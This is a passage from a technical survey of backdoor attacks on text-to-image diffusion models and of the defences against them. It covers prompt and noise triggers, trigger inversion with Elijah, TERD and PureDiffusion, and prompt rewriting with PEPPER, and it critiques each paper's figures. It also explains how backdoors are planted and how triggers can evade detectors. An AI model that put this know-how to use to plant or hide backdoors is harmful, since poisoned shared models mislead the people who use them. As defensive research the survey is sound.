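Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID fails on BadT2I when the target is an object. In their example, an invisible character in the prompt makes the model draw a bicycle instead of a motorbike. The bicycles appear in as many different scenes as the motorbikes would have, so the densities of triggered and harmless prompts overlap almost completely.

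For such cases, UFID can use an extra score from CLIP, which measures how well the picture matches the prompt. A poor match makes UFID more likely to flag the input. For example, a bicycle is a poor match for "motorbike", and the defender can detect this without knowing that the bicycle is the target. With the extra score, the AUC was 94% when the target was an object, 90% for a patch and 86% for a style, on 100 prompts of each type written by ChatGPT.

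The extra score is a sensible addition, and it still needs only prompts and images. But a clean model also ignores parts of complicated prompts, and the score would count that as suspicious. A small test on prompts written for the test can't show how often this happens with real users' prompts.

In Wang, Gu and colleagues' 2026 comparison, UFID had an AUC of 45.2% on BadT2I with a one-token trigger, so they presumably tested it without the extra score. They knew of no other black-box detector (one that needs only prompts and images). BlackMirror, published the same year, is also black-box, but UFID is the one that other groups have repeatedly tested.

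### TNC-Detect: jumps in the predicted noise

Wang, Gu and colleagues consider an auditor who has to check a company's image service without seeing the model's weights. The company supplies a log of the noise the model predicted at each denoising step. Their detector, TNC-Detect, looks for jumps in this log. The full defense, TNC-Defense, also includes a repair method called TNC-Detox.

The detector measures the mean squared difference between the noise predictions at neighbouring steps:

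TNC_t = MSE(ε̂_t, ε̂_{t−1}).

Here ε̂_t is the noise the model predicts at step t. For a harmless prompt, the prediction changes smoothly. Wang, Gu and colleagues found that the difference rises sharply at some steps when a trigger pulls the picture towards the attacker's target.

The company also runs 500 harmless prompts, from which the auditor calculates the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of this difference at each step. TNC-Detect flags a prompt if its difference exceeds

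τ_t = μ_t + k_t σ_t

at any step in the checked period, which with the default settings seems to cover roughly the first 30 of 50 steps. The multiplier k_t is 2.5 where harmless prompts vary most and rises to 6 where they vary least.

These invented figures show a prompt that passes at an early and a late step but not in between:

| Step | μ | σ | k | Threshold | This prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
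| Early | 0.050 | 0.010 | 2.5 | 0.075 | 0.060 |
| Middle | 0.030 | 0.006 | 4.25 | 0.056 | 0.070 |
| Late | 0.010 | 0.002 | 6 | 0.022 | 0.012 |

The multiplier varies across steps because a single exceptional step is enough to raise an alarm. If the differences were normally distributed and independent, a multiplier of 2.5 at each of 30 steps would flag about 17% of harmless prompts. Neighbouring steps are not independent, so the real rate would be lower. Even so, a low multiplier at every step would raise too many false alarms, while a high one would miss anomalies in the early steps, where the differences vary a lot even for harmless prompts.

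Wang, Gu and colleagues tested TNC-Detect on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with MS-COCO captions. The cells give the accuracy and then the AUC, in per cent:

| Attack | UFID | NaviT2I | TNC-Detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one token | 50.9 / 45.2 | 91.4 / 95.4 | 93.8 / 96.7 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 58.9 / 60.3 | 74.5 / 85.8 | 91.2 / 95.8 |
| EvilEdit | 54.2 / 49.5 | 63.4 / 74.8 | 74.4 / 80.4 |
| VillanDiffusion | 91.9 / 98.0 | 93.9 / 100 | 96.2 / 100 |
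| DreamBooth | 66.7 / 71.4 | 52.7 / 65.8 | 74.9 / 81.3 |
| Average | 64.5 / 64.8 | 75.1 / 84.4 | 86.1 / 90.8 |

TNC-Detect's average detection accuracy was 86.1%, compared with 75.1% for NaviT2I, so the paper's headline gain of 11% is in percentage points. The gain in AUC was 6.4 points. About two-fifths of the accuracy gain comes from the DreamBooth backdoor, which acts too late for NaviT2I's first-step measurement to detect. On one-token BadT2I and VillanDiffusion, TNC-Detect was only about two points more accurate. The tests did not include Rickrolling.

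TNC-Detect's 74.4% accuracy on EvilEdit may understate how well it detects working backdoors. If the detection tests used the same weak backdoor as the repair tests (46.8% success) and included the triggered prompts on which it failed, a detector that flagged only the prompts on which it worked, and all of them, would be 73.4% accurate on a balanced set.

TNC-Detect also worked on newer models, though somewhat less well. On SDXL, its average AUC over four attacks was 82.5%, compared with 76.3% for NaviT2I. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which uses a transformer, Wang, Gu and colleagues instead measured the difference between successive partly denoised images. TNC-Detect's AUC was then 83.0% for one-token BadT2I and 92.1% for the sentence version. NaviT2I scored 50.5% on both, about chance, although it did well against Rickrolling on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

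TNC-Detect needs a separate baseline for each guidance scale (the s in the generation formula), because detection became much worse when users changed the scale and the baseline stayed at 7.5. Accuracy stayed between 93.1% and 96.5% when the number of denoising steps varied from 20 to 500.

The auditor must also trust the company's logs. Predicted noise reveals less than the weights do, but a company may still worry that a competitor could use it to copy the model. Wang, Gu and colleagues suggest processing encrypted logs in a sealed computing environment that releases only the verdict and the abnormal steps, but they have not built or tested this.

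### STEDF: traces in the weights

STEDF works partly by examining the model's weights. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed it in *STEDiff* alongside a faster attack, and both use two observations. First, planting a backdoor causes gradients, the corrections that training makes to the weights, to accumulate abnormally, which they call enrichment. Second, only a few denoising steps matter much for planting the backdoor. By concentrating on these steps, the attack plants a backdoor up to 15 times as fast and uses 82% less graphics memory.

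Training adds corrections to a model's starting weights, so an unusual concentration of corrections could leave a pattern in the finished weights that a defender can find. STEDF models this pattern together with anisotropy (unevenness between directions) across the denoising steps. The defender therefore needs the checkpoint, so a customer of a hosted service couldn't use the method.

Pan and colleagues report a detection rate of up to 99.8% for STEDF. This is a best case, and it means little without the false alarm rate. It also isn't comparable with TNC-Detect's average accuracy. Wang, Gu and colleagues did not include STEDF in their comparisons, and neither did *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, so a defender can't yet tell how it compares with the other detectors.

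Legitimate fine-tuning also concentrates changes in some weights, particularly when a user trains a small adapter on one subject. A useful test of STEDF would have to include many harmless checkpoints fine-tuned this way, as well as attacks, such as EvilEdit, that calculate new weights without training.

### Changing the words before they reach the model

A defender might break a trigger by altering the prompt if the trigger has to appear exactly as the attacker planned. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that alters prompts in a fixed sequence. It first replaces look-alike characters with ordinary Latin ones. It then swaps some words for synonyms or translations, so "white cat" might become "white gato". Finally, it deletes, inserts or swaps letters at random, which can turn "beautiful car" into "beautful car".

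The program lowered the success rate of all three attacks tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with two triggers. For Rickrolling and textual inversion, the rate fell from 100% to zero. For VillanDiffusion, it fell from 99% to 28% with the trigger "latte coffee" and from 100% to 30% with "mignneko". Rickrolling was the easiest case because replacing a look-alike letter removes the trigger.

The effect on picture quality is less clear. The FID on 3,000 harmless face descriptions fell by 6 to 13 points. A lower FID normally means better pictures, but it is hard to see why misspelled prompts would improve a model. The FID does not measure whether each picture matches its prompt, so a model that draws good faces can score well even if they lack the requested hairstyle.

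In later tests, the program reduced image quality much more. *PEPPER* compared it with other defences on an EvilEdit backdoor, with the trigger "mb pen" in short prompts. The FID rose from 12 without a defence to 85 with the program, and the backdoor still worked in 32% of cases as measured with GPT-4o, or 63% as measured with CLIP. Chew and colleagues, who wrote both papers, suggest that random letter changes can alter a prompt's meaning, for example by turning "pen" into "pan".

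*Trigger without Trace* (2025) tested the program against IBA, whose trigger is a sentence structure. The attack still succeeded in 35% of cases, as one would expect, because swapping a noun for its synonym leaves the grammar intact. Pictures also matched harmless prompts much less closely. The same paper introduced IBA, and its test let the program swap every word, so swapping fewer words might have done less damage.

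### PEPPER: different words for a similar picture

Replacing words in a prompt with ordinary synonyms can fail to stop a backdoor because the attack often affects words close in meaning to the trigger. In an EvilEdit model, "beautiful cat" produced a zebra, and so did "pretty neko" (neko is Japanese for cat). On the "mb pen" backdoor, neither synonym replacement nor a request to paraphrase the prompt reduced the attack success rate below 99%.

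PEPPER rewrites the caption to avoid these related words. For example, it might change "latte coffee" to "beige beverage". The main tests use the language model GPT-4.1 as the rewriter. PEPPER also adds details to the caption, which helps because several attacks work less well in long prompts.

Chew and colleagues attribute the effect of length to the fixed total of attention in each region. If M tokens share that total equally, the trigger gets 1/M of it, so going from 10 tokens to 25 would reduce its share from 10% to 4%. But equal sharing is a poor assumption for a trigger that dominates the picture, and the explanation fits EvilEdit better than VillanDiffusion.

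The table gives attack success rates in per cent, as judged by GPT-4o. The short prompts have the form "a photo of" followed by the trigger, and the long ones are 100 MS-COCO captions with the trigger added:

| Attack and trigger | Short, no defence | Short, PEPPER | Long, no defence | Long, PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, Oriya letter | 94 | 0 | 52 | 0 |
| Rickrolling, Armenian letter | 99 | 0 | 59 | 0 |
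| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 100 | 100 | 97 | 73 |
| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 53 | 0 | 39 | 3 |
| VillanDiffusion, V in brackets | 97 | 8 | 41 | 12 |
| Textual inversion, "beautiful car" | 100 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| Textual inversion, V in brackets | 100 | 1 | 42 | 0 |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 100 | 21 | 5 | 5 |
| EvilEdit, "mb pen" | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

EvilEdit hardly worked in long prompts even without a defence, so its low success rates there with PEPPER are weak evidence that PEPPER works. Short prompts are a better test for EvilEdit, and in those PEPPER removed most of the effect. PEPPER was most reliable against Rickrolling and textual inversion, which change how the text is represented.

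PEPPER failed most clearly on the trigger "latte coffee", which Chew and colleagues also use to illustrate how the method works. In short prompts, rewriting did not reduce the attack's success at all. VillanDiffusion changes the image network, and its effect may have spread to every description of a milky coffee. A rewrite with a more distant meaning would probably avoid triggering the backdoor, but the user would then not get a picture of a latte.

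Picture quality also suffered, with FID rising by 8 to 10 points on long prompts for every backdoor. On short prompts it rose by as much as 29 points, although it fell by 5 for one VillanDiffusion trigger. Chew and colleagues attribute most of this to harmless changes of style, since a prompt like "a photo of a beautiful car" allows many different pictures.

The examples suggest that the content changes as well. PEPPER turned a "high stone tower" into "a tall granite pillar" and a car into a "metallic chariot". It rewrote "a photo of sks" as a photograph of rifles on a workbench, presumably because the SKS is a rifle. This removed the attacker's target, but a user who typed the meaningless trigger by accident would have got a picture of weapons. Three people checked 200 pictures for the target, and their results almost always matched those from GPT-4o and CLIP. They did not judge whether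 the pictures showed what the user had asked for.

PEPPER doesn't depend on a large commercial language model. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the attack success rate in long prompts was 64% for "latte coffee" and at most 12% for the other triggers.

UFID and PEPPER complement each other because UFID catches the whole-image backdoors that survive PEPPER's rewriting. When Chew and colleagues combined them, the attack success rate on short prompts was zero as judged by GPT-4o, even with "latte coffee". As judged by CLIP, it was still 30% for "beautiful cat" and 12% for one VillanDiffusion trigger, so the paper's claim that all success rates were zero holds only for the GPT-4o results.

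## Reconstructing triggers hidden in the starting noise

The triggers discussed so far were in the prompt, but an attacker can also hide one in the random noise from which generation starts, by adding a fixed pattern such as a white square or a stop sign. The pattern is a grid of numbers, so a defender can search for it by gradient descent, adjusting a guess in small steps to reduce an error. This is one form of trigger inversion, which means reconstructing an unknown trigger from the model.

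The attack requires someone to put the trigger pattern into the starting noise, but most image software generates its own noise, and a user who only types a prompt cannot change it. The attack is more realistic when users can supply the noise or when the attacker also controls the software around the model. It can also work in inpainting (filling in the missing part of a picture), because the user supplies a picture that can contain the trigger.

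### How a shifted start leads to a chosen picture

In ordinary training, the developers mix an image x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε.

The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises to the last step T, so x_T is practically pure noise. Generation starts at T. For the poisoned examples, the attacker replaces x₀ with the target x₀* and adds the trigger δ:

x_t = √ᾱ_t x₀* + b(t)δ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε.

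The function b(t) sets how much of the trigger is present at each step. Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, describe three attacks in this general form:

| Attack | b(t) | Noise | Software that runs the denoising steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 1 − √ᾱ_t | Unchanged | Ordinary |
| TrojDiff | (1 − γ)√(1 − ᾱ_t) | Multiplied by γ | The attacker's version |
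| VillanDiffusion | Depends on the type of model | Unchanged | Ordinary |

With a common noise schedule of 1,000 steps, √ᾱ_T is about 0.006. A BadDiffusion example at step T is therefore 0.6% target and 99.4% trigger, plus noise of the usual strength. The network learns to turn noise centred on zero into ordinary pictures and noise centred on δ into the target.

TrojDiff requires more of the attacker, because its backdoor works only with an altered sampler, the program that applies the network step by step. But the target can be a whole class of pictures, such as horses, instead of one fixed image.

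### Why the network gives the trigger away

Suppose an image has only one pixel and the trigger is δ = 2. At the first denoising step, the backdoored network receives 2.4, which is the trigger plus noise of 0.4. The ordinary sampler subtracts only what the network reports as noise. If the network reported 0.4, the sampler would never remove the trigger from the picture. The attacker therefore trains the network to report the noise plus a share of the trigger, ε + λ_t δ. For BadDiffusion,

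λ_t = √(1 − ᾱ_t) / (1 + √α_t),

where α_t is the factor by which ᾱ_t shrinks at step t. At the first denoising step, α_t is 0.98 and λ_t is 0.50, so the network reports 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4.

A defender who doesn't know δ can add a candidate τ to several samples of noise and average the network's outputs. The noise averages out and the share of the trigger remains. With noise values of 0.4 and −0.4, an idealised network behaves like this:

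| Network | Candidate τ | Inputs | Outputs | Average output | Half of τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 2 | 2.4, 1.6 | 1.4, 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Backdoored | 3 | 3.4, 2.6 | 2.4, 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Clean | 2 | 2.4, 1.6 | 2.4, 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Either | 0 | 0.4, −0.4 | 0.4, −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns agree at the true trigger, but they also agree at zero, so an inversion method has to avoid returning zero as the trigger. The defender never needs the target image, because it makes up only 0.6% of the input at this step and does not affect the share λ_t δ.

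TrojDiff is different because its altered sampler subtracts the trigger itself, so the attacker trains the network to report only the noise.

### Elijah: the first denoising step

An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, built the first method of this kind for diffusion models. It runs only the first denoising step and looks for the τ that minimises

‖ mean of M(ε + τ, T) − 0.5τ ‖,

where M is the network and the mean is over many samples of noise. The search starts from random values between 0 and 1. An and colleagues chose the factor of 0.5 by trying values from 0 to 1 on some of their models and keeping the one that gave the best detection. This is almost exactly what the formula for BadDiffusion gives, but it doesn't fit TrojDiff, where the network reports none of the trigger.

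Every model, even a clean one, yields some τ, so the defender needs a further test. Elijah adds τ to fresh noise, generates 16 pictures and computes two numbers. The uniformity score is the average distance between pairs of pictures, which is low if they all show the same target. The total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, and it is high when a clean model produces noisy pictures from the unfamiliar input.

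A defender who has examples of other attacks can train a classifier on these numbers to decide whether a model has a backdoor. If the defender has only clean models, they can instead choose a threshold that flags 5% of them.

An and colleagues tested 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. Most generated faces or small images (32 × 32 pixels) like those in the CIFAR-10 collection. The classifier, trained on attacks other than the one under test, was 98% accurate on TrojDiff and 100% accurate on the other two attacks. With the 5% threshold, the uniformity score alone caught at least 92% of the backdoored models in every group. The false alarm rate is less certain because the test set included only a fifth of the clean models, about 30, so a single false alarm would make the rate about 3%.

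Elijah is also the only one of these inversion methods that includes a way to repair the model. It freezes a copy of the backdoored network and trains the original so that its output for noise with τ matches the copy's output for the same noise without τ. A second loss term keeps the outputs for clean noise unchanged, and a third is the ordinary training loss on clean images.

The third term was necessary because, without it, 20 updates disabled the true trigger but a new search found another pattern that still produced the target. With all three terms, the attack success rate fell by 96% for one type of model and by nearly 100% for the rest, while the FID rose by 3% on average. The backdoored model can supply the clean pictures, since it generates normal images when the trigger is absent. Ordinary fine-tuning on a tenth of the real training data left the backdoor intact.

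The method looks only at the first step, so an attacker might try to evade it by leaving that step clean and starting the shift at the next one. When An and colleagues tried this, the backdoor didn't work.

### TERD: cancelling the unknown share

A defender doesn't normally know which attack to expect, and so doesn't know λ_t either. Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, remove it from the calculation. They add the same candidate r to two different samples of noise, subtract the true noise from each output and compare what is left:

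‖ [M(x_t(ε₁, r), t) − ε₁] − [M(x_t(ε₂, r), t) − ε₂] ‖ − μ‖r‖.

In the one-pixel example with r = 2, subtracting the noise from each output gives 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0 and 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0. The difference between the two results is zero whatever the share was. The last term, with a small weight μ, rewards a larger r to steer the search away from the empty answer.

This loss can single out the true trigger only because real networks respond erratically to inputs unlike those they were trained on, a behaviour the derivation leaves out. In the idealised table, the difference is also zero for r = 3 and for the clean network. Mo and colleagues show that the true trigger makes the first part of the loss zero, but they do not show that other patterns make it nonzero.

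To compute the loss, the defender also needs x_t, which contains the unknown target. TERD deals with this in two stages:

1. For 3,000 rounds, it uses only the noisiest 1% of the steps and puts random noise in the target's place. Mo and colleagues prove that the substitution matters less as t grows. They also assume that b(t) is close to 1 there.
2. For another 1,000 rounds, it generates a picture from the current r in 10 quick denoising steps and uses that as its guess at the target. This lets it use the least noisy steps as well.

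Either stage alone gave an average distance of 22 to 24 from the true trigger, and the two together gave 18.3. (The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences over all pixel values.)

For the verdict, TERD examines the recovered trigger and ignores the pictures. For each pixel value it computes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between noise shifted by r and ordinary noise. When the noise keeps its usual strength, this equals r²/2. TERD then takes the mean and variance over the image. Two invented triggers on 100 pixels show why it needs both:

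| Trigger | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels shifted by 2 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| All 100 pixels shifted by 0.4 | 0.08 | 0 |

A small patch trigger mostly raises the variance, while a trigger that covers the whole image raises the mean. TERD flags a model if either value is more than three standard deviations above its average for clean models. Because this test doesn't compare output images, diverse outputs don't help an attack with many targets avoid detection.

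TERD also uses the recovered trigger to check individual inputs, by comparing how probable a sample of noise is with the shift r and without it. An approximate r is enough because, with ordinary noise strength, a typical triggered input looks more probable with the shift whenever r is closer to δ than zero is.

TERD made no errors in its main tests on CIFAR-10, which used 100 clean models and 120 backdoored ones, 20 for each attack setting. It also made none on face models with larger images. The inversion took 11 to 24 minutes on an A100 graphics card, less than 1% of the time needed to train such a model. Mo and colleagues do not repair the model, although a defender could presumably use the reconstructed trigger in Elijah's repair method.

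They criticise Elijah's factor of 0.5 as a compromise between BadDiffusion, for which they give a limit of 1, and TrojDiff, for which the value is 0. But with the common noise schedule, their formula for BadDiffusion gives 0.50. Their criticism does hold for TrojDiff. In their tests on that attack, Elijah with a trained classifier put clean and backdoored models in the same class.

### PureDiffusion: following the shift through several steps

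Truong and Le (2024), in *PureDiffusion*, return to Elijah's approach and extend it beyond the first step. They derive the formula for λ_t given above and point out that it contains only the noise schedule, so it is the same for every trigger. The search then minimises

mean of ‖ M(x_t, t) − λ_t τ ‖²

over randomly chosen steps. To reach step t, the method starts from noise with τ added and runs the suspicious model forward, so any target in the model appears without the defender supplying it.

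The defender can also measure λ_t. Truong and Le plant their own trigger in a copy of the model and record how much of it appears in the network's output at each step. In both cases, the defender has to assume a type of attack, because λ_t depends on b(t), though not on the trigger itself. For example, planting a BadDiffusion trigger gives the values for BadDiffusion.

The 2024 version used the first 10 denoising steps. Truong and Le tested it on BadDiffusion with ten trigger-target pairs. On average, the recovered triggers produced the target in 89% of attempts, the same rate as the true triggers, compared with 50% for Elijah's. The individual rates are all multiples of 6.25%, which suggests only 16 pictures per test. The recovered triggers were only slightly closer to the true ones than Elijah's were, with an average distance of 32.0 compared with 35.2. A backdoored model evidently responds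 to a range of patterns, so the search can find one that works without finding the original.

The gain probably comes from the extra steps ruling out patterns that produce the right response once but don't keep moving the picture toward the target. More accurate values of λ_t probably don't explain it, because with the common schedule, λ_t is 0.50 throughout the first 50 steps for BadDiffusion, the same as Elijah's factor.

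The 2025 version uses the first 50 steps and adds a second loss, which compares two samples of noise much as TERD does. In an ablation, triggers found with the first loss alone worked in 93% of attempts but were at a distance of 29.8 from the true triggers. The figures were 73% and 19.3 with the second loss alone, and 93% and 18.3 with one loss used after the other.

Truong and Le combine the two earlier ideas. They flag a model if its pictures are at least five times as varied without the recovered trigger as with it, or if the trigger's KL divergence exceeds a threshold set using clean models.

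The "gray-box" version is meant for defenders who can't see the weights, but it requires planting a trigger in a copy of the model and computing gradients through the network, and both steps normally need the weights. In practice, the method suits someone who has downloaded the checkpoint.

The derivation for TrojDiff produces a nonzero λ_t, although the training target Mo and colleagues give contains no part of the trigger. The method still did well on TrojDiff, so the derivation may matter less than the search.

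### Comparing the methods on the same models

The 2025 paper tests all three methods on 100 clean and 200 backdoored CIFAR-10 models. The default triggers are those supplied with the attacks, such as a grey box or a small stop sign. The difficult ones include warning signs and a larger stop sign. The cells give the share of backdoored models caught and then the false alarm rate, in per cent. The last column is the average distance from the true trigger for the difficult set:

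| Attack | Method | Default triggers | Difficult triggers | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Elijah | 89.1 / 53.2 | 25.0 / 49.9 | 37.6 |
| BadDiffusion | TERD | 96.2 / 0 | 11.7 / 0 | 28.5 |
| BadDiffusion | PureDiffusion (2025) | 100 / 0 | 92.6 / 0 | 17.5 |
| TrojDiff | Elijah | 43.2 / 12.8 | 15.9 / 17.2 | 25.0 |
| TrojDiff | TERD | 92.5 / 0 | 65.5 / 0 | 15.6 |
| TrojDiff | PureDiffusion (2025) | 100 / 0 | 98.3 / 0 | 6.7 |
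| VillanDiffusion | Elijah | 11.5 / 39.9 | 8.2 / 31.6 | 31.6 |
| VillanDiffusion | TERD | 88.9 / 3.9 | 5.8 / 13.8 | 26.8 |
| VillanDiffusion | PureDiffusion (2025) | 100 / 0 | 76.2 / 4.3 | 17.7 |

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so a distance of 17.5 means a typical error of about 0.3 per value, and a distance of 37.6 means about 0.7. Pixel values in these models usually run from −1 to 1, so even the best recovered triggers are rough.

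The comparison comes from the developers of one of the methods, and Elijah's scores are far below those in its own paper. On VillanDiffusion, Elijah flagged clean models more often than backdoored ones, which suggests that the thresholds or settings didn't carry over. TERD's near-perfect scores on default triggers agree with its own results, so its sharp drop on the difficult ones is more convincing. However, TERD's false alarm rate for VillanDiffusion rose from 3.9% to 13.8% between the two sets, which is odd because clean models contain no trigger.

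Truong and Le report that each inversion takes about 40 seconds on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Planting a trigger in a copy first would presumably take much longer. An and colleagues give no inversion time.

An attacker can use the same search. The 2025 method starts from the planted trigger and adjusts it until the model responds more strongly. The adjusted trigger worked every time after 20 rounds of backdoor training, while the original worked about 90% of the time after 100 rounds.

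### Which triggers are hard to recover

Small triggers were still detectable in these tests. Elijah detected TrojDiff triggers from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 pixels, and TERD made no errors with sizes from 4 × 4 to 14 × 14. In the 2025 tests, the larger of two stop-sign triggers was usually harder to recover. On standard diffusion models (DDPMs), PureDiffusion's recovered trigger produced the target in 91% of attempts for the 14-pixel sign and 69% for the 18-pixel sign, while TERD's never produced it for either. On score-based models, another type of diffusion model, PureDiffusion's trigger worked in over 99% of attempts for both signs, and TERD's worked in 68% for the smaller sign and 46% for the larger.

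The detail of the pattern seems to matter more than its size, but it doesn't fully explain how hard a trigger is to recover. With the same warning-sign trigger on the standard models, TERD's recovered trigger worked in 97% of attempts when the target was a cat and never when it was a hat. On the score-based models, the rates were 43% and 9%. A defender therefore can't predict the difficulty from the trigger alone.

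Results on weakly trained backdoors conflict. Elijah detected BadDiffusion when only 5% of the training data was poisoned, and TERD detected backdoors at 2%, but Truong and Le found that both methods recovered poor triggers at 10%. Truong and Le used a stop-sign trigger and measured how often the recovered trigger produced the target. The earlier tests reported whether each method flagged the model, how well Elijah's repair worked, and how well TERD's input-level check worked. A rough reconstruction may be enough to succeed on all of these earlier tests.

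A faint trigger is hard to detect even when the defender knows it exactly. In that case, the false alarm rate of TERD's input-level check on noise of ordinary strength depends only on the trigger's length ‖δ‖. The rate is below one in a million at a length of 10 but 31% at a length of 1, because clean noise and noise containing the trigger overlap. The attacker's network also has to tell these two kinds of noise apart. When Mo and colleagues shrank TrojDiff's trigger to a tenth of its strength, TERD's detection got worse, but the model's ordinary pictures also got worse, badly enough for a person to notice.

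Truong and Le also tested backdoors with three targets and triggers kept close to Gaussian noise in size. The cells again give the share caught and the false alarm rate, in per cent:

| Attack | Comparing the pictures | Measuring the trigger | Flagging if either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three targets | 52.5 / 6.8 | 97.1 / 1.2 | 97.9 / 1.1 |
| Near-Gaussian trigger | 96.5 / 1.8 | 23.7 / 7.1 | 97.0 / 0.8 |

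When a backdoor has several targets, the pictures it produces are diverse, so comparing them, as Elijah does, no longer reveals it. A near-Gaussian trigger has a low KL divergence, which is the measure TERD relies on, so TERD can miss it. Combining the two tests is sensible, but a rule that flags a model when either test does must raise at least as many false alarms as each test alone, so the false alarm rates in the last column can't be right if the thresholds were the same throughout.

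### DisDet: testing the noise directly

A service that accepts starting noise from users can check it without reconstructing a trigger. *DisDet* (Sui, Phan and colleagues, 2024) measures the KL divergence between a histogram of the incoming noise values and that of ordinary noise. Clean samples also differ slightly from one another, so the threshold is the average divergence for clean noise plus three standard deviations, which should pass more than 99.8% of clean inputs.

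The DisDet check takes almost no compute and doesn't need the model, the target or a candidate trigger. Both papers by Truong and Le mistakenly describe DisDet as choosing among candidate triggers. Sui and colleagues report that it detected all the triggers from earlier attacks. It can show only whether someone has tampered with the noise, not whether a model is backdoored.

A histogram also discards the position of each value. Suppose an attacker multiplies the noise by 0.8, which leaves a variance of 0.64, and adds a fixed pattern with a variance of 0.36. The total variance is 1, the same as for clean noise. If the pattern's values follow a bell curve, the histogram will look normal even though the pattern is the same every time. Sui and colleagues trained a trigger to keep the score below the threshold, and nearly 100% of the triggered inputs passed. TERD's input-level check also uses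 the positions, so it might catch such a pattern if the inversion has recovered it.

### Why these methods miss a trigger in the prompt

When the trigger is a word, the starting noise is the same as in any other generation. Its mean is still zero, so there is no δ to recover. On a model with a Rickrolling backdoor, an inversion method would examine an image network that the attacker never changed. Even if it worked correctly, it would find no trigger in the noise and report the backdoored model as clean. DisDet would also pass every input, because the noise is unchanged.

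Mo and colleagues exclude prompt triggers because they expect a defender to handle them by purifying the text encoder or by human inspection. These defenses don't cover EvilEdit or BadT2I, which change the image network. Truong and Le exclude attacks on the text encoder.

VillanDiffusion includes both noise-triggered and caption-triggered attacks. The detection rates above apply to its noise triggers, not to the version that responds to "mignneko" in a caption.

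The evidence that noise triggers can be reconstructed comes from models that take no prompt. The one most like Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which also works on compressed images but was trained only on faces. Elijah and TERD both detected VillanDiffusion's noise backdoor in it. In a text-to-image model, the output also depends on the prompt, so the defender would have to choose a prompt to use when searching for the trigger. An empty prompt is the obvious choice, but it might not activate a backdoor that needs both a word and a noise pattern.

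## Searching a model for a text trigger

A word trigger is harder to reconstruct than a noise pattern because tokens are discrete. No token lies halfway between "latte" and "kitty", so gradient descent cannot move from one to the other in small steps.

The defender also doesn't know how long the trigger is, or whether it has fixed words. In Wang and colleagues' tests of DAA, the triggers ranged from a single look-alike letter to a pattern that no list of candidate words contains, a sequence of eight parts of speech beginning with a determiner, a noun and a preposition.

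The defender also doesn't know the target, so it is unclear what the search should look for in the output. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) describes how to audit a shared model for a particular concept, but the auditor has to name the concept first. The backdoor may be in the text encoder, the UNet or an adapter, so a search of only one component can miss it. Some defences don't search for the trigger. *Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (2025), for example, assumes that the defender already knows the trigger phrase.

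### How long an exhaustive search would take

CLIP's vocabulary has 49,408 tokens, including the start and end markers. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vᵏ possible triggers of length k. If one check takes 0.41 seconds, the search takes this long:

| Trigger length | Candidates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 49,408 | 5.6 hours |
| 2 tokens, in order | 2.4 billion | 32 years |
| 3 tokens, in order | 121 trillion | 1.6 million years |

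The 0.41 seconds per check is an assumption, and an optimistic one if each check requires a finished picture. At the 14 seconds per picture in T2IShield's tests, checking only single-token triggers would take eight days.

Even the single-token search could miss a one-token trigger. If a backdoor turns dogs into cats, the prompt "a photo of" followed by the trigger contains no dog to replace. The defender would have to try each token in many prompts.

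### Where trigger inversion came from

Trigger inversion began with image classifiers. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) credits Neural Cleanse as the first method. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign other images to that class. A backdoor provides a shortcut to its target class, so the change for that class should be unusually small. If the sizes for five classes are 90, 85, 95, 88 and 12, the last class is the suspected target.

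A text-to-image model has no list of classes to compare in this way. Truong and colleagues noted in their 2024 survey that inversion methods for diffusion models had covered only image-based triggers. Since then, researchers have developed an inversion method for text encoders and ways to scan adapters for triggers. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a method that recovers a text trigger by gradient descent through the UNet.

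One difficulty in trigger inversion is choosing what to minimise. If the trigger determines the whole picture, the method could search for an input that minimises the differences between generated pictures. There is no equally obvious measure of success when the trigger changes only part of the picture.

Work on language models shows that a direct search over tokens can find triggers in an easier setting. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tests its discrete search on text classifiers, where the defender at least has a short list of possible targets. The search recovered the triggers "mb" and "Tell me seriously." in most cases. Some older methods also found "mb" in certain models, but they fell much further behind on the three-token phrase.

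### AMDET: searching between the words

A text encoder first looks up each token in a table of vectors. A defender can skip the table and insert any vector, then adjust its numbers by gradient descent. The defender is then searching a continuous space instead of a list of words, much as in the search for a noise pattern.

*Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector called AMDET that uses this idea. AMDET relies on a form of assimilation that occurs in the text encoder, before the image network runs. In triggered prompts, the encoder's output vectors for different tokens had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, clearly higher than in harmless prompts.

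The likely cause is the encoder's attention. In a harmless prompt, the tokens attend mostly to the start marker, but in a triggered prompt they attend mostly to the trigger, whose content then spreads to all of them. Wang and colleagues support this with a proof, but it assumes that attention is more concentrated in triggered prompts. It also assumes that the trigger contributes about as much content as an ordinary word, and that the start marker contributes much less.

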